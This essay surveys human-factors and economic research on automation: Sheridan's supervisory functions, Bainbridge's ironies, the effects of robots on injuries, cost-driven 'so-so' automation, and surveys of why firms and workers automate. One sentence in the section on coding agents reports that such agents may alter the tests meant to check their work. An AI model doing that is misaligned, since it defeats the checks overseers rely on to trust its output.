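# Why tasks are automated, and why people still monitor automated systems

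## Automation, monitoring and the work left to people

Automation is the use of a machine or computer program to do all or part of a task that a person did or could have done. Dishwashers and aircraft autopilots are both examples. In large or dangerous systems, a person usually still starts the machine, watches it and steps in when it fails. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people and equipment work together, have examined this arrangement for decades, mostly in cockpits, power stations and chemical plants. It has recently spread to desk work, where programmers and others now give whole assignments to AI systems and check the results.

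In a chemical plant, for example, a closed vessel may hold a reaction that gives off heat. The product is good only if the mixture stays close to 80 °C. If the temperature climbs far above that, the reaction speeds up, gives off still more heat and may run out of control. A sensor measures the temperature, and a small computer, the controller, compares each reading with the target and opens or closes a valve that lets cooling water flow around the vessel. An operator in a control room sees the temperature on a screen among many other readings. In an older plant, the operator would have turned the valve by hand.

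Holding the vessel at 80 °C is a task, meaning a unit of work with a recognisable result. The operator's job is a bundle of such tasks, including starting each batch, taking samples, keeping the log and calling a mechanic when a pump leaks. Rodrigues, Fernández-Macías and Sostero (2021) define a task as the smallest unit of work in an economic process, and say that employers bundle tasks into jobs. "Smallest" is hard to apply strictly, because holding a temperature can itself be divided into reading the sensor, comparing the reading with the target and moving the valve, and a machine may do one of these and leave the rest to a person. The difference in size between a task and a job matters more. When an engineer installs the controller, one task moves to a machine, which changes the operator's job but does not eliminate it.

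Definitions of automation differ slightly. *Automation* (2003), a chapter in the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard for equipment that people operate, uses the word only for functions that a human formerly carried out. Read strictly, that would exclude a plant that had an automatic controller from its first day, since nobody there ever turned the valve by hand. A definition that adds "or could have done" includes such a plant.

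Monitoring means watching or checking an automated system to notice when it goes wrong. In the plant, the operator follows the temperature on the screen and listens for alarms. Takeover means a person resumes control of an automated task or corrects it. For example, the operator switches the controller to manual and sets the valve directly.

The controller applies one rule that an engineer wrote in advance. An AI agent has far more latitude, because it plans and takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) contrasts agents with AI tools such as autocomplete, which help a person who is still doing the task. An agent asked to repair a fault in a program may search the files, edit several of them, run the program and try again, without anyone having specified those steps.

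### Sheridan's six functions

Engineers call the human side of this arrangement supervisory control. The name comes from a comparison with a manager who gives staff general directions, leaves the details to them and reads their summaries. In his short essay *Automation*, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology engineer Thomas B. Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning.

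All six can occur in a single day at the plant when something goes wrong. Before the batch starts, the operator and a process engineer plan what to make, what temperature it needs and which limits it must not cross. Programming turns that plan into instructions the controller can execute, such as a target of 80 °C and an alarm at 85 °C. The operator then monitors the batch as it runs. If the temperature reading begins to climb although the cooling valve is already wide open, the operator has to diagnose the problem. The cause could be a blocked water line, an overdose of one ingredient, or a faulty sensor that reads too high. If the sensor is at fault, the mixture is really too cold, and adding more cooling makes matters worse. Intervening means acting on the diagnosis, perhaps by opening a second cooling line or stopping the flow of ingredients. Learning comes afterwards. If the water line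 had clogged, the operator notes it and asks for more frequent cleaning, and the next plan takes that into account.

Sheridan's list was slightly different in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (1984). It had "teach" where the essay has "programming", and discovering when the machine fails or completes its task in place of diagnosing. The paper's diagram, which is more useful here, places a computer between the person and the process, creating two loops. In the lower loop, the controller repeatedly reads the sensor and moves the valve, with no person involved. In the upper loop, the operator reads the computer's display and sends it new instructions from time to time. The operator therefore observes and acts on the vessel largely through the computer. If the display is misleading, the operator starts diagnosing from a false picture.

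A person need not perform every function in the scheme. In the plant, an alarm already does part of the monitoring, and a safety system might shut the vessel down before anyone intervenes. The scheme also does not specify who should perform each function. Sheridan thought that the proper human role in each setting remained difficult to understand, even with the functions separated.

### Bainbridge's ironies

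Sheridan's list describes the supervisor's work in an orderly way, but the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge found much less order in how operators end up with that work in practice. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a brief paper for control engineers, mainly covers process plants like the one above, with some examples from the flight deck.

In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in the United States had a serious accident, and investigators named operator errors among the causes. According to Strauch, in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), managers, designers and regulators responded by calling for human operators to be eliminated from such systems, and Bainbridge's paper was one of those that explained why eliminating them could make things worse.

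Bainbridge defined an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, attribute to her a stronger definition, in which an irony is a solution that expands a problem instead of removing it. This resembles the opening of her paper, where she wrote that automation may expand problems with the human operator, but it is not her definition of the word. The difference has some practical importance. Under her definition, a plant could become safer overall after automation and still contain ironies, because the people who expected to be rid of the operator's difficulties would still have them in another form.

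Two of Bainbridge's ironies concern designers. Designers who regard operators as unreliable and inefficient may try to remove them from the system, but designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems. For example, if an engineer chooses a cooling valve that is too small for the hottest week of summer, an operator will have to deal with a fault that no operator caused. The point is plausible, but Bainbridge gave no figures for the share of failures that designers' errors cause. She reported that people who had collected such data were reluctant to publish them because some kinds of error are reported more readily than others and investigators may disagree about where an error began.

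The other irony about designers is that those who try to eliminate the operator still leave that person the tasks they cannot think how to automate. Bainbridge described plants in which normal running and shut-down may be automatic while start-up and abnormal conditions remain manual. Engineers can write rules for a steady run because the plant behaves much the same from one hour to the next, but they cannot easily write one for a fault that nobody has seen before. So the operator ends up with what Bainbridge called "an arbitrary collection of tasks", and the designer may have given little thought to the displays, training or practice those tasks require. Automating whatever can be automated and giving people the remainder can be called leftover allocation. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) counted it as a form of "automation abuse", in which designers and managers automate without due regard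 for the effect on human performance and the operator's role becomes a by-product.

People may be the right ones to handle the tasks that automation leaves over, because unusual situations are where human judgement is worth having. Bainbridge could accept much of that, but she objected to how operators are given these tasks and to the loss of the easy work that used to go with them. Somebody who adjusts a valve all day also learns how the vessel behaves, and automation removes that chance to learn.

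Bainbridge found that operators of an automated system have two general duties left. They monitor the automatic equipment, and if it is not working properly, they either take over or call someone more experienced. Occupational data from the United States still fit this description. O*NET, a national database of occupations, lists the tasks of *Chemical Plant and System Operators* with an importance score for each. Watching instruments and listening for warning signals scores highest at 94, followed by regulating or shutting down equipment in an emergency at 93 and operating the process from a control panel at 92. These differences are too small to mean much, but the two duties are rated at least as important as running the plant.

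Monitoring an automated system and taking over from it are both harder than they sound. The monitor has to check a system that was installed because it does the work better than the monitor can, and the skill needed to take over fades while the machine does the work. Taking over requires practised manual control to steady the vessel, and knowledge of the process and its present state to find the fault.

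Her best-known claim follows from this: the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be. Suppose a plant's first controller can handle only ordinary temperature drift, and the operator steps in every week. Its replacement can also handle a failed pump or a broken sensor by switching to spares, so the operator steps in only once a year. When that happens, the controller and its spares have already failed to solve the problem, and there is little left to rely on except the operator, who has had almost no practice.

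Hollnagel and Dekker drop the "may" in her sentence when they restate the claim. Her argument gives a reason to think that individual interventions become more important as systems improve, but it does not show that people contribute more in total, and she presented no measurements of this. She also recognised that an operator cannot help when a failure unfolds within a few seconds, and she wanted a reliable automatic response to such failures, whatever it cost. Strauch counted some 1,800 scholarly works citing the paper by late 2016 and judged that the problems it raised were still unresolved.

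### A programmer and a coding agent

Software developers have recently taken on a similar role. They assign work to coding agents, which are AI agents that write and change programs and run commands on a computer, and supervise them as they work. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use such agents, and 57% reported that they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reason for intervening, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Most of these interventions therefore seem closer to steering than to an emergency shutdown. Because the respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, the survey is stronger evidence that developers supervise agents than of how well they do it. 83% said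 that agents reduced their workload, though many also found supervising them mentally demanding.

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 experienced developers working with their usual agents and then asked them to draw how they supervised. Much of Sheridan's cycle reappeared, with some changes. Planning and programming largely merged, because a plan in ordinary language already serves as the agent's instructions. Some developers at times stopped watching the agent while it ran and turned to other work or, in one case, YouTube. Developers treated checking the finished result as a separate stage, and corrected faults either by instructing the agent again or by editing the code themselves. Some of the learning went into written files that guide the agent on later tasks. The resemblance to Sheridan's cycle may be partly due to the researchers explaining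 his framework to the participants before they drew, although they told them that they need not follow it.

Coding agents also differ from the plant's controller in that they fill in what their instructions leave open and may alter the tests meant to check their work, as *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) points out. The equivalent in the plant would be a controller that could choose its own target temperature and recalibrate its own sensor.

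### Why automate, and why keep people?

Sheridan wrote in his essay that automation has not replaced people and never will. The "never" is a forecast, and the essay is not a reliable guide to what machines would later do, since it listed language translation among the promises that had come to nothing, and machine translation is now an everyday product. He gave more specific reasons in a talk at a December 1988 workshop that Oak Ridge National Laboratory helped to organise. He said that robots could not generally be trusted in uncertain environments, so people had to plan for them, monitor them and take over when they failed. He also suggested that the ultimate reason to keep an operator might be to choose between conflicting objectives, as when a higher temperature would yield more product but reduce the margin of safety. Everything else might eventually become automatic, he said, although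 he doubted it.

Better machines could make mistrust a weaker reason for keeping people involved, but someone would still have to choose between output and safety, however good the controller became. Bainbridge added that some operations are not worth the cost of automating, and that the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component. Which of these reasons still hold depends partly on what people wanted from the machine in the first place.

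## Four reasons for automating a task

In *An introduction to human factors engineering*, Wickens, Gordon and Liu (1997) sort designers' reasons for automating a task into four rough categories. The task may be dangerous or impossible for people. People may be able to do it only with difficulty and not very well. A machine may help them do more than they could unaided. Or the technology may simply be available and inexpensive. The first three reasons concern people and their work. Wickens, Gordon and Liu view the fourth, which concerns the machine, noticeably less favorably.

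The categories overlap, as the authors admit. They are still worth considering separately, because the reason for automating a task affects what a person has left to do afterwards and how to tell whether the automation worked.

### Danger and impossibility

The textbook's clearest example of danger as a reason to automate is the remote handling of hazardous material. In the late 1940s, engineers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States built mechanical arms for work with radioactive substances. The worker stood behind a shielding wall, looked through a thick window and moved a pair of grips, and a linkage copied each movement on the far side. These arms automated very little, since the worker still made every movement. Later systems put a computer between the operator and the arm, so that the operator can give a target position and the machine moves to it.

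Distance protects operators but makes their job harder. Wickens and colleagues list time delays, poor depth perception and the loss of feeling in the hands among the problems of remote manipulation. Some danger may also remain. In April 2025 the Tokyo Electric Power Company used a telescopic device to take a second tiny sample of melted fuel from a wrecked reactor at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, where the radiation around the fuel is too strong for people to approach it. Staff steered the device by camera, but others had to set it up close to the reactor. The company had halted its first attempt in August 2024 because a crew had put the pipes that push the device in the wrong order.

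The textbook's examples of "impossible" tasks include finding the square root of a six-digit number and factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying variables behind many related measurements. People can do both on paper, given long enough, so "impossible" here means that nobody can do them in a useful time. A task may also be impossible only for a particular person. The textbook mentions automatic readers for people with impaired sight, and phone apps now use AI to read letters aloud or describe what is in front of the camera.

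In these cases the person chooses what to ask for and what to do with the answer, but checking the answer is harder. An operator who used to turn a valve by hand can judge an automatic controller against that experience, but a blind person cannot look at the letter to see whether the app has read it correctly. They can ask a sighted friend, try a different app or notice that the result makes no sense. The less of a task someone could do before the machine came, the more they depend on such indirect checks.

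### Factory robots and injuries

If robots take over dangerous work, injuries should fall where companies install them. Economists have tested this mostly with industrial robots, reprogrammable machines that weld, paint, assemble and carry things.

Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial Robots, Workers’ Safety, and Health*, used injury records from about 80,000 American workplaces a year between 2005 and 2011. The records did not show which workplaces had robots, so the researchers estimated each local labour market's exposure by combining its 1990 mix of industries with the national growth of robots in each industry. An area with many car factories counts as more exposed than one with many hospitals. Something else, such as a local boom, could affect both robot purchases and injuries. To reduce this problem, the researchers used the spread of robots in the same industries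 in Europe to isolate the part of the American growth that came from better technology.

The researchers found that an extra 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers, which is one standard deviation of their measure, lowered injuries by about 1.2 a year per 100 full-time workers, from an average of 7.1. In manufacturing the fall was 1.75. The actual growth in robots over the period was much smaller than one standard deviation, so they estimate that it reduced injuries by roughly 0.33 per 100 workers. Areas that later gained many robots were not already getting safer in the late 1990s, which makes a pre-existing trend a less likely explanation.

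The evidence of a benefit is weaker for more severe injuries. Gihleb and colleagues found a clear fall in a broad category of injuries that led to time off, restricted duties or a transfer to another job, but no significant effect when they counted only injuries that kept people away from work. The researchers point out that employers may report those cases unreliably, but one would have hoped to see the clearest benefit there.

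The measure is a rate per worker, so having fewer workers who could get hurt would not by itself lower it. Robots could still have lowered it by removing the most dangerous jobs, which is the aim of automating for safety, so it matters what happened to the people who used to do those jobs. The same increase in exposure raised deaths from drug and alcohol abuse by about 10%, and residents of the more exposed areas reported about half a day more of poor mental health a month, compared with an average of 3.7 days. The researchers found no significant effect on suicide.

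These figures cover everyone in an area, including people who had lost a factory job or feared losing one, so they are not evidence that working beside a robot harms mental health. Gihleb and colleagues also followed 6,228 people in Germany between 1994 and 2016. Greater exposure to robots there was associated with about 5% less disability and no significant change in mental health or life satisfaction. They think this is probably because robots did not cause disruptive job losses in Germany. If they are right, the harm comes from what happens to displaced workers in the labour market, and a safety assessment that covers only the factory will miss it.

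Ang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Automation and Diverging Health Risks*, also looked at deaths. They compared 33 American states and found that a 10% increase in robot exposure reduced nonfatal injuries per worker by 0.9% but increased fatal ones by 1.3%. They estimate that this amounted to about 33,000 fewer injuries and 42 more deaths a year from 1996 to 2010. Using economists' standard estimates of what people will pay to avoid injury and death, they calculate that the extra deaths offset 14% to 27% of the benefit from fewer injuries.

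The result on deaths is hard to explain. Ang and colleagues cite a review of American records that identified 41 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2017. That is fewer than two a year, so robots hitting or crushing people can hardly account for 42 extra deaths a year. One of the causes that rose significantly was a category covering tools, ladders and other equipment. The work left to people after automation, such as repairs, may be more dangerous than the work that was automated, or something else may have changed in the same states at the same time. Ang and colleagues partly disagree with Gihleb and colleagues on mental health, finding that hospital admissions for conditions linked to despair, such as alcohol and drug abuse, fell overall where robots spread but rose among the middle-aged.

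European results are more favourable on deaths, but not very consistent. *The impact of robots on workplace injuries and deaths*, by De Simone, Guarascio and Reljic, studied manufacturing between 2011 and 2019, covering 15 industries in 18 countries according to the think tank ITIF (2025). In their working paper, 10% more robots reduced injuries by 1.96% and deaths by only 0.066%. A later summary by the same team, *Do robots save lives and prevent workplace injuries?*, published by the robot industry's trade federation, IFR, links the increase in robots to 3.2% fewer injuries and 4.3% fewer deaths. The two sets of figures use different scales, so their sizes are not comparable. But deaths fall far less than injuries in the first set and more than injuries in the second, so I would not rely on either estimate for deaths.

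According to the IFR summary of the European research, injuries and deaths fell in technologically advanced industries such as electronics and pharmaceuticals, but not in low-tech manufacturing, where most of them occur. The effect was stronger in countries such as Austria and Germany, where works councils have a right to share in decisions, and there was no effect where firms only have to consult the councils. The researchers suggest that low-tech firms compete more on cost, and so are less likely to reorganise the work when they buy a robot.

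Raw trends are weaker evidence than studies like these. VoxDev, a website on development economics, reports that China's stock of industrial robots grew by 495% between 2013 and 2019 while workplace accidents fell by about 82%. Robots may well have helped, but the two trends alone don't show how much of the drop came from robots rather than from new safety rules or the decline of dangerous industries.

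### Difficulty

Many tasks are within people's abilities but tire them, bore them or demand more precision than they can sustain. Wickens and colleagues note that the border between "difficult" and "impossible" is fuzzy, and illustrate both with arithmetic. A calculator makes a hard square root practical, and it also multiplies numbers that people could multiply in their heads, though with more effort and more mistakes.

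The clearest reason to automate a task is that people tire. An assembly worker can fit the same part several thousand times a day, but the repetition strains the body and lowers morale, while a robot fits the last part in the same way as the first. A pilot can correct any one small deviation in an aircraft's height or heading, but cannot make every such correction for ten hours. An autopilot repeatedly measures the deviation and corrects it while it is still small, so over many hours it holds height and heading more precisely than a pilot can.

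The other main example is watching for rare events. A car's oil pressure may be normal for years and then drop within seconds. A driver who relied on a gauge would have to keep glancing at it, nearly always for nothing, and would eventually stop. A warning light needs the driver's attention only when the pressure drops. The ground proximity warning system in aircraft works similarly. It monitors the aircraft's position and movement relative to the ground and alerts the pilot if there is a danger of collision. Wickens and colleagues credit it with saving many lives.

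The range of tasks that are difficult for people and easy for machines has changed. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people and machines each do better. He gave people the advantage in detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns and improvising. A chapter published by O'Reilly calls the list obviously out of date, since sensors and computers now outperform people in several of the categories. The 1997 textbook is also dated. It described automatic speech recognition as facing severe challenges, but people now routinely dictate messages to their phones.

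Coding agents are a recent example of automating a task because it is difficult. Suppose a developer wants to rename a function that appears in slightly different ways across 400 files. A person can do this, but it takes hours and they will probably miss a few places. An agent can do the searching and editing. The developer then has to decide whether the change was a good idea and whether the program's tests would have caught a mistake.

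Automation can leave a person with the same difficulty that justified it, which Wickens and colleagues count among Bainbridge's ironies. A reliable autopilot or robot hardly ever fails, so its supervisor is again watching for rare events. Automating the task may still be worthwhile, since the machine may fail far less often than a tired person would. But a fair evaluation compares the old manual system with the machine and its supervisor together.

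### Extending what people can do

The third category is augmentation, in which the machine helps with part of a task and the person still does the rest. Wickens and colleagues give examples for memory, prediction and planning.

Their example for memory is a telephone service. People easily forget a number between hearing it and dialling it, so an automated operator could show the number on a small display, or dial it directly for a charge of 17 cents. A recent equivalent is software that records a meeting, writes it up and lists who agreed to do what. The people in the meeting still talk and make the decisions, but they have less to remember.

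A predictive display relieves people of a different mental operation. It uses the present state of a process and its rate of change to show where the process will be shortly if nobody intervenes. In the chemical plant with a target of 80 °C and an alarm at 85 °C, a vessel at 81 °C is close to its target but will reach the alarm limit in two minutes if its temperature is rising by 2 °C a minute. An experienced operator might work that out from the last few readings, but a display can show it continuously for every vessel in the plant. The operator still has to judge whether the trend will continue, because a simple projection doesn't account for events such as a colleague being about to add a cold ingredient.

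Planning aids similarly help people make choices. A program might propose several routes around a storm, with the fuel and time each would need, and leave the crew to choose. The crew may have information the program lacks, such as that a passenger is ill and needs to land soon.

Of the four reasons, this one in principle leaves the most to the person, but in practice a system meant to help can end up taking over. The telephone service that displays a number helps the caller to dial, while the one that dials has taken over that step. A crew that always accepts the first route on the list has in effect handed the choice to the system, although the designers intended only to inform the crew. Whether a system extends someone's ability or replaces it therefore depends on both its design and how people use it.

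Companies also use the term extension more loosely. Fortune (2019) quoted Tye Brady, the chief technologist of Amazon Robotics, as saying that warehouse robots can "extend human capability" by shifting people to problem-solving and common sense. In the textbook's sense, an aid makes someone better at the task they are doing. Brady was describing a change to the whole job, in which machines take over some tasks so that people can do others. His claim is true only if the remaining job contains more problem-solving.

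### Because the technology is there

The last category covers functions that designers automate "simply because the technology is there and inexpensive", as Wickens and colleagues put it, even if automation does little or nothing for the user. One of them complains of long struggles with automated telephone menus to get answers that a human operator would have given in seconds, and assumes that the company finds the computer much cheaper. They also complain that some automatic features in household appliances and vehicles add very little and are more likely to break than the manual versions they replaced.

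Guidance for designers often warns against this. PIARC's *Automation and Human Factors*, written for people who design road transport systems, advises that designers should not automate something just because they can, and that economic benefit may influence a design but should not dictate it. The design standard of the FAA, the US aviation regulator, is stricter. It allows automation only where it improves the performance of the system without reducing human involvement, situation awareness or human performance. Read literally, that would rule out most of what people call automation, since an autopilot reduces the pilot's involvement by flying the plane. The standard is more sensible as a general principle that designers should have to show a gain in performance, and not just a low cost.

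This kind of automation also involves the least thought about what people will do afterwards. For staff, it is the purest form of leftover allocation, and customers may get some of the work too. A caller who listens to seven options and presses a number does part of the sorting that a switchboard operator used to do.

### The cost condition

Economists treat low cost as the normal reason for automating. A firm that cares only about cost will automate a task when the machine's cost per task is lower than the worker's. If a worker costs *w* an hour and completes *a* tasks in that time, and a machine costs *r* an hour and completes *m*, the firm automates when *r/m* < *w/a*.

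If a worker costs $30 an hour and completes 10 tasks in that time, each task costs $3.00. A machine that costs $15 an hour and completes 6 tasks does them for $2.50 each. The firm saves 50 cents a task, or about 17%, even though the machine is slower. A machine that does a job less well than a person may also replace them because it costs less, if customers accept the lower quality or have no alternative.

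Small changes can reverse the decision. If the machine managed only 5 tasks an hour, it would also cost $3.00 per task, and there would be no saving. There would also be no saving if the worker cost $25 an hour instead of $30. The machine's $15 an hour has to cover all its costs, including its purchase price spread over its working life, energy, repairs and the time people spend checking its results.

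Taxes can also make automation the less expensive choice for a firm. Suppose $6 of the worker's $30 is payroll tax. The tax is a real expense for the firm, but for the country it only moves money from the firm to the government. Without the tax, the worker costs $2.40 a task, less than the machine. Automating would still save the firm 50 cents a task, but the country as a whole would spend slightly more on the same task.

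### "So-so" automation

The economists Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation "so-so" when it is just good enough to replace workers but hardly more productive than they were. The machine that costs $2.50 a task fits this description. A much better machine, by comparison, also costs $15 an hour but completes 60 tasks in that time.

| | Worker | So-so machine | Much better machine |
|---|---|---|---|
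| Cost per hour | $30 | $15 | $15 |
| Tasks per hour | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| Cost per task | $3.00 | $2.50 | $0.25 |
| Saving on 1,000 tasks | | $500 | $2,750 |
| Hours of paid work replaced | | 100 | 100 |

Both machines replace 100 hours of paid work for every 1,000 tasks, so the workers' immediate loss is the same, but the better machine saves the firm more than five times as much. That saving can later create work elsewhere. If the firm lowers its prices, customers buy more from it or have money left for other things. If it keeps the saving as profit, its owners may spend or invest it. The worse machine saves only 50 cents a task, which leaves little for lower prices or profit.

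Workers may therefore have more to fear from mediocre machines than from brilliant ones. In *The Wrong Kind of AI?*, Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that recent technology has leaned too far towards automation and too little towards creating new tasks in which people can be productive. They blame this for weak demand for labour, rising inequality and slower productivity growth, and warn that AI is heading the same way. The arithmetic above supports only part of that argument, because it explains why a small saving brings small benefits but not how much of today's automation is so-so. Finding that out requires measuring the savings task by task, and the answer for AI can change quickly as the systems improve.

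A small saving for the firm can even be a loss overall if other people bear some of the cost. Suppose a telephone menu saves a company 50 cents a call but takes three more minutes of the caller's time. If callers value their time at $15 an hour, those minutes are worth 75 cents, and the menu leaves the company and the caller together 25 cents worse off. The company has no reason to count the caller's minutes unless annoyed customers leave.

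A good defense of cheap automation is that it can give people things they could never have afforded. Someone who gets an official letter in a foreign language may have no money for a translator. A free machine translation then takes no work away from a translator, because the person would otherwise not have understood the letter. A telephone menu can also give out a bank balance at three in the morning, when a small bank would have no one at the switchboard. People who can't call during working hours perhaps gain more from this than a textbook author who can.

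The strength of this reply depends on how large the saving is and who gets it. When the cost of a task falls from $3.00 to $2.50, the firm gains new customers only if it lowers its price, and then only those willing to pay something between the two amounts. When the cost falls to 25 cents or nearly nothing, many people may get the service for the first time. So the argument from access is strong for machine translation but rather weak for so-so automation, unless the machine offers something staff could not, such as an answer at night.

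### One system, several reasons

An autopilot belongs in more than one of these categories. Wickens and colleagues list it under difficulty, because it flies precisely and spares pilots the fatigue of long flights. They also list it as an aid that pilots switch on temporarily when they are busy with other duties, and elsewhere they say it saves fuel, which falls under cost.

These purposes lead to different work for the pilot. A pilot who uses the autopilot for five minutes while replanning the route soon takes the controls again and stays in practice, but one who uses it to avoid fatigue, or to save fuel on every flight, spends hours watching it. The equipment may be identical, so no one can tell what the human job will be like from a label such as "decision aid" or "autopilot" alone.

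Driverless taxis, which now carry paying passengers in several American cities, combine even more reasons. Human drivers get tired, drink and look at their phones, so difficulty and danger are both reasons to automate driving. Driverless taxis also extend what people can do, by letting a blind passenger travel alone, and they save the driver's wage. Staff in a remote office still respond when a car signals for help, and other workers charge and clean the cars and fetch those that get stuck.

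We can separate the reasons by which features of the system each one requires. Automatic braking and lane-keeping would prevent some crashes with a driver still in the seat, so safety alone does not obviously require removing the driver, whereas saving the driver's wage does. A company could answer that a person who only watches a nearly perfect car is an unreliable safeguard, so removing the driver is also safer. That may be true, but the company has to support the claim with crash data, and saving on wages would give it a reason to make the claim even if it were false.

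Warehouses are a better place to test such claims because injury figures can be compared with what companies say. *Fortune* reported that Brady called worker safety Amazon's top priority and also said that the efficiency of people and robots working together let the company pass on a lower cost to its customers. The trade press also makes both safety and business arguments. Occupational Health & Safety's *Robotic Solutions for the Three D's* (2026) sets out the business case for robots and presents them as a way to take warehouse workers out of harm's way, in an industry where 5.5 of every 100 workers are injured each year, compared with 2.7 across the economy.

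Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran compared Amazon's robotic warehouses with its traditional ones. SuchScience's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds* reports that they studied more than 140 warehouses. Severe injuries such as broken bones were 40% lower in the robotic warehouses, while non-severe injuries such as sprains and repetitive strain were 77% higher, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025). The robots had taken over much of the heavy lifting and long walks. But workers in the robotic warehouses wrote online that managers expected far more of them, in some cases that they pick two to three times as many items an hour.

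Other figures look worse for Amazon. OnLabor, a blog on labour law, cites a union-backed report in which the rate of serious injuries in 2019 was 54% higher at the company's robotic sites than at its others. The findings probably conflict mostly because they use different definitions of a serious injury. Burtch and his colleagues count an injury as severe if the worker misses work, and as non-severe if it leads only to lighter duties. If the report's figure includes lighter-duty cases, both sets of figures can be right.

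The pace of work is better evidence of Amazon's reasons than the interviews are. If Amazon had wanted only to protect its workers, it could have let the robots do the walking and kept the old targets, which would have made the job easier. Instead, it raised the targets to use the time saved for more output. Workers then made the same reach and twist many more times an hour, which is how strains develop. Safety may still have been a sincere aim, and injuries also cost an employer money. But companies usually track safety by the working days they lose, and by that measure a warehouse can look safer while more of its workers are in pain.

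## The reasons firms, workers and users give

Amazon's targets are evidence of one company's reasons for automating. Researchers have also asked firms, workers, consumers and the people who build AI agents directly about their reasons. Most respondents want to save time or get better results. Few mention danger or low cost, but the questionnaires rarely offered those answers, so this is weak evidence that those reasons are unimportant.

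### What firms say

The largest survey is the US Annual Business Survey of 2019, for which the Census Bureau sampled more than 300,000 firms. Firms that had used AI between 2016 and 2018 could choose one or more of six reasons for doing so. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics published the results as *Motivation for artificial intelligence technology adoption and utilization*. Of the firms that used AI, 49.4% wanted to improve the quality or reliability of processes, 37.1% to upgrade outdated processes, 27.6% to automate tasks performed by labour, and 23.9% to expand their range of goods or services. Adopting standards or accreditation was a reason for 11.8%, and 18.2% had some other reason.

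These figures come from a small group of early adopters, and they predate the language models that most firms now mean when they talk about AI. *Automation and the Workforce* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), which analyses the same survey, reports that only 3.2% of American firms used AI at the time.

The figure for labour also depends heavily on whether firms are weighted by size. A simple count of firms gives a shop with four employees the same weight as a bank with 40,000. When Acemoglu and colleagues weighted the answers by employment, the share of AI users who cited automating labour rose to 55%, so large firms must have chosen that answer much more often than small ones. A likely reason is that setting up automation has a fixed cost, which a firm recovers sooner if it has a lot of similar work.

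When firms are weighted by number of workers, 65% of robot users cited automating labour as a motive, compared with 30% to 35% of firms using other automatic equipment or specialised software. Quality was still the most common motive for each technology. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Three Results From Recent Research on Advanced Technology Use and Automation* reports that the firms citing quality employed 68% to 80% of the workers at user firms, depending on the technology.

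Automating labour was a motive for 38.3% of AI users in manufacturing and 40.2% in accounting and bookkeeping, but only 18.1% in transport and warehousing.

The Census Bureau has since tracked AI use in a more frequent survey, but economists who studied firms' motives in 2026 still used the 2019 answers. Newer evidence on AI agents comes from a much smaller sample. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build agents and analysed the 86 systems already in use or on trial. Of the 66 builders who gave their reasons, 80% cited higher productivity and 72% cited fewer hours of human work. Only 18% wanted to reduce the need for expertise from several fields, and 12% wanted to reduce risk.

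The answer about hours is more informative than the one about "productivity", which could mean more output from the same staff or the same output from fewer people. In interviews with 20 teams, those using the most expensive models said that running them cost very little compared with paying the doctors or senior engineers who would otherwise do the work. This is the cost condition from the previous section, except that running costs leave out the time people spend checking.

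Pan and colleagues think reducing risk ranks low partly because it is hard to measure. A team can time a task with and without an agent in an afternoon, but showing that the agent has prevented mistakes may take months. The ranking may partly reflect which benefits teams can show their managers. Yet only 39% of builders had compared their agent with people or ordinary software doing the same work. The researchers recruited largely through AI events and their own networks, and warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates for the whole field.

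### What workers and users want to hand over

Workers and their employers may want different things. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. The workers rated 844 computer-based tasks from their own occupations by how much they would want an AI to do the whole task. Even after first being asked how much they enjoyed the task and how worried they would be about losing their job, they gave 46.1% of the tasks an average rating above the midpoint of the five-point scale.

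Workers who gave a task at least the middle rating could choose several of six reasons. In 69.4% of these cases, they said automation would free their time for higher-value work. They called the task repetitive or tedious in 46.6% of cases, expected better quality in 46.6%, and found the task stressful or draining in 25.5%. These figures leave out everyone who wanted little or no automation. The most popular reason also depends on workers deciding how to use the time they save, but Amazon's warehouses raised targets instead.

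People who did the same task often disagreed about whether they wanted it automated. After Shao and colleagues adjusted for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, differences between tasks explained only about 5% of the variation in ratings. The share was about 40% in a subset of 238 tasks, but the researchers picked those tasks partly because workers agreed about them. A list of tasks that workers want automated is therefore only a rough guide to what any one worker wants.

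Workers gave their reasons for resisting automation in a different part of the survey, where they described aloud how they imagined using AI in their daily work. About 28% voiced fears or other negative feelings. Of these, 45.0% did not trust AI to be accurate or reliable, 23.0% feared that it would replace them, and 16.3% thought it lacked human qualities. About 6% of all participants therefore mentioned replacement, but they had not yet been asked about it, so the share who worry about it is probably higher. When workers later rated tasks, they were somewhat less keen to automate those they enjoyed or thought their job depended on. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks scored above the midpoint for desire to automate.

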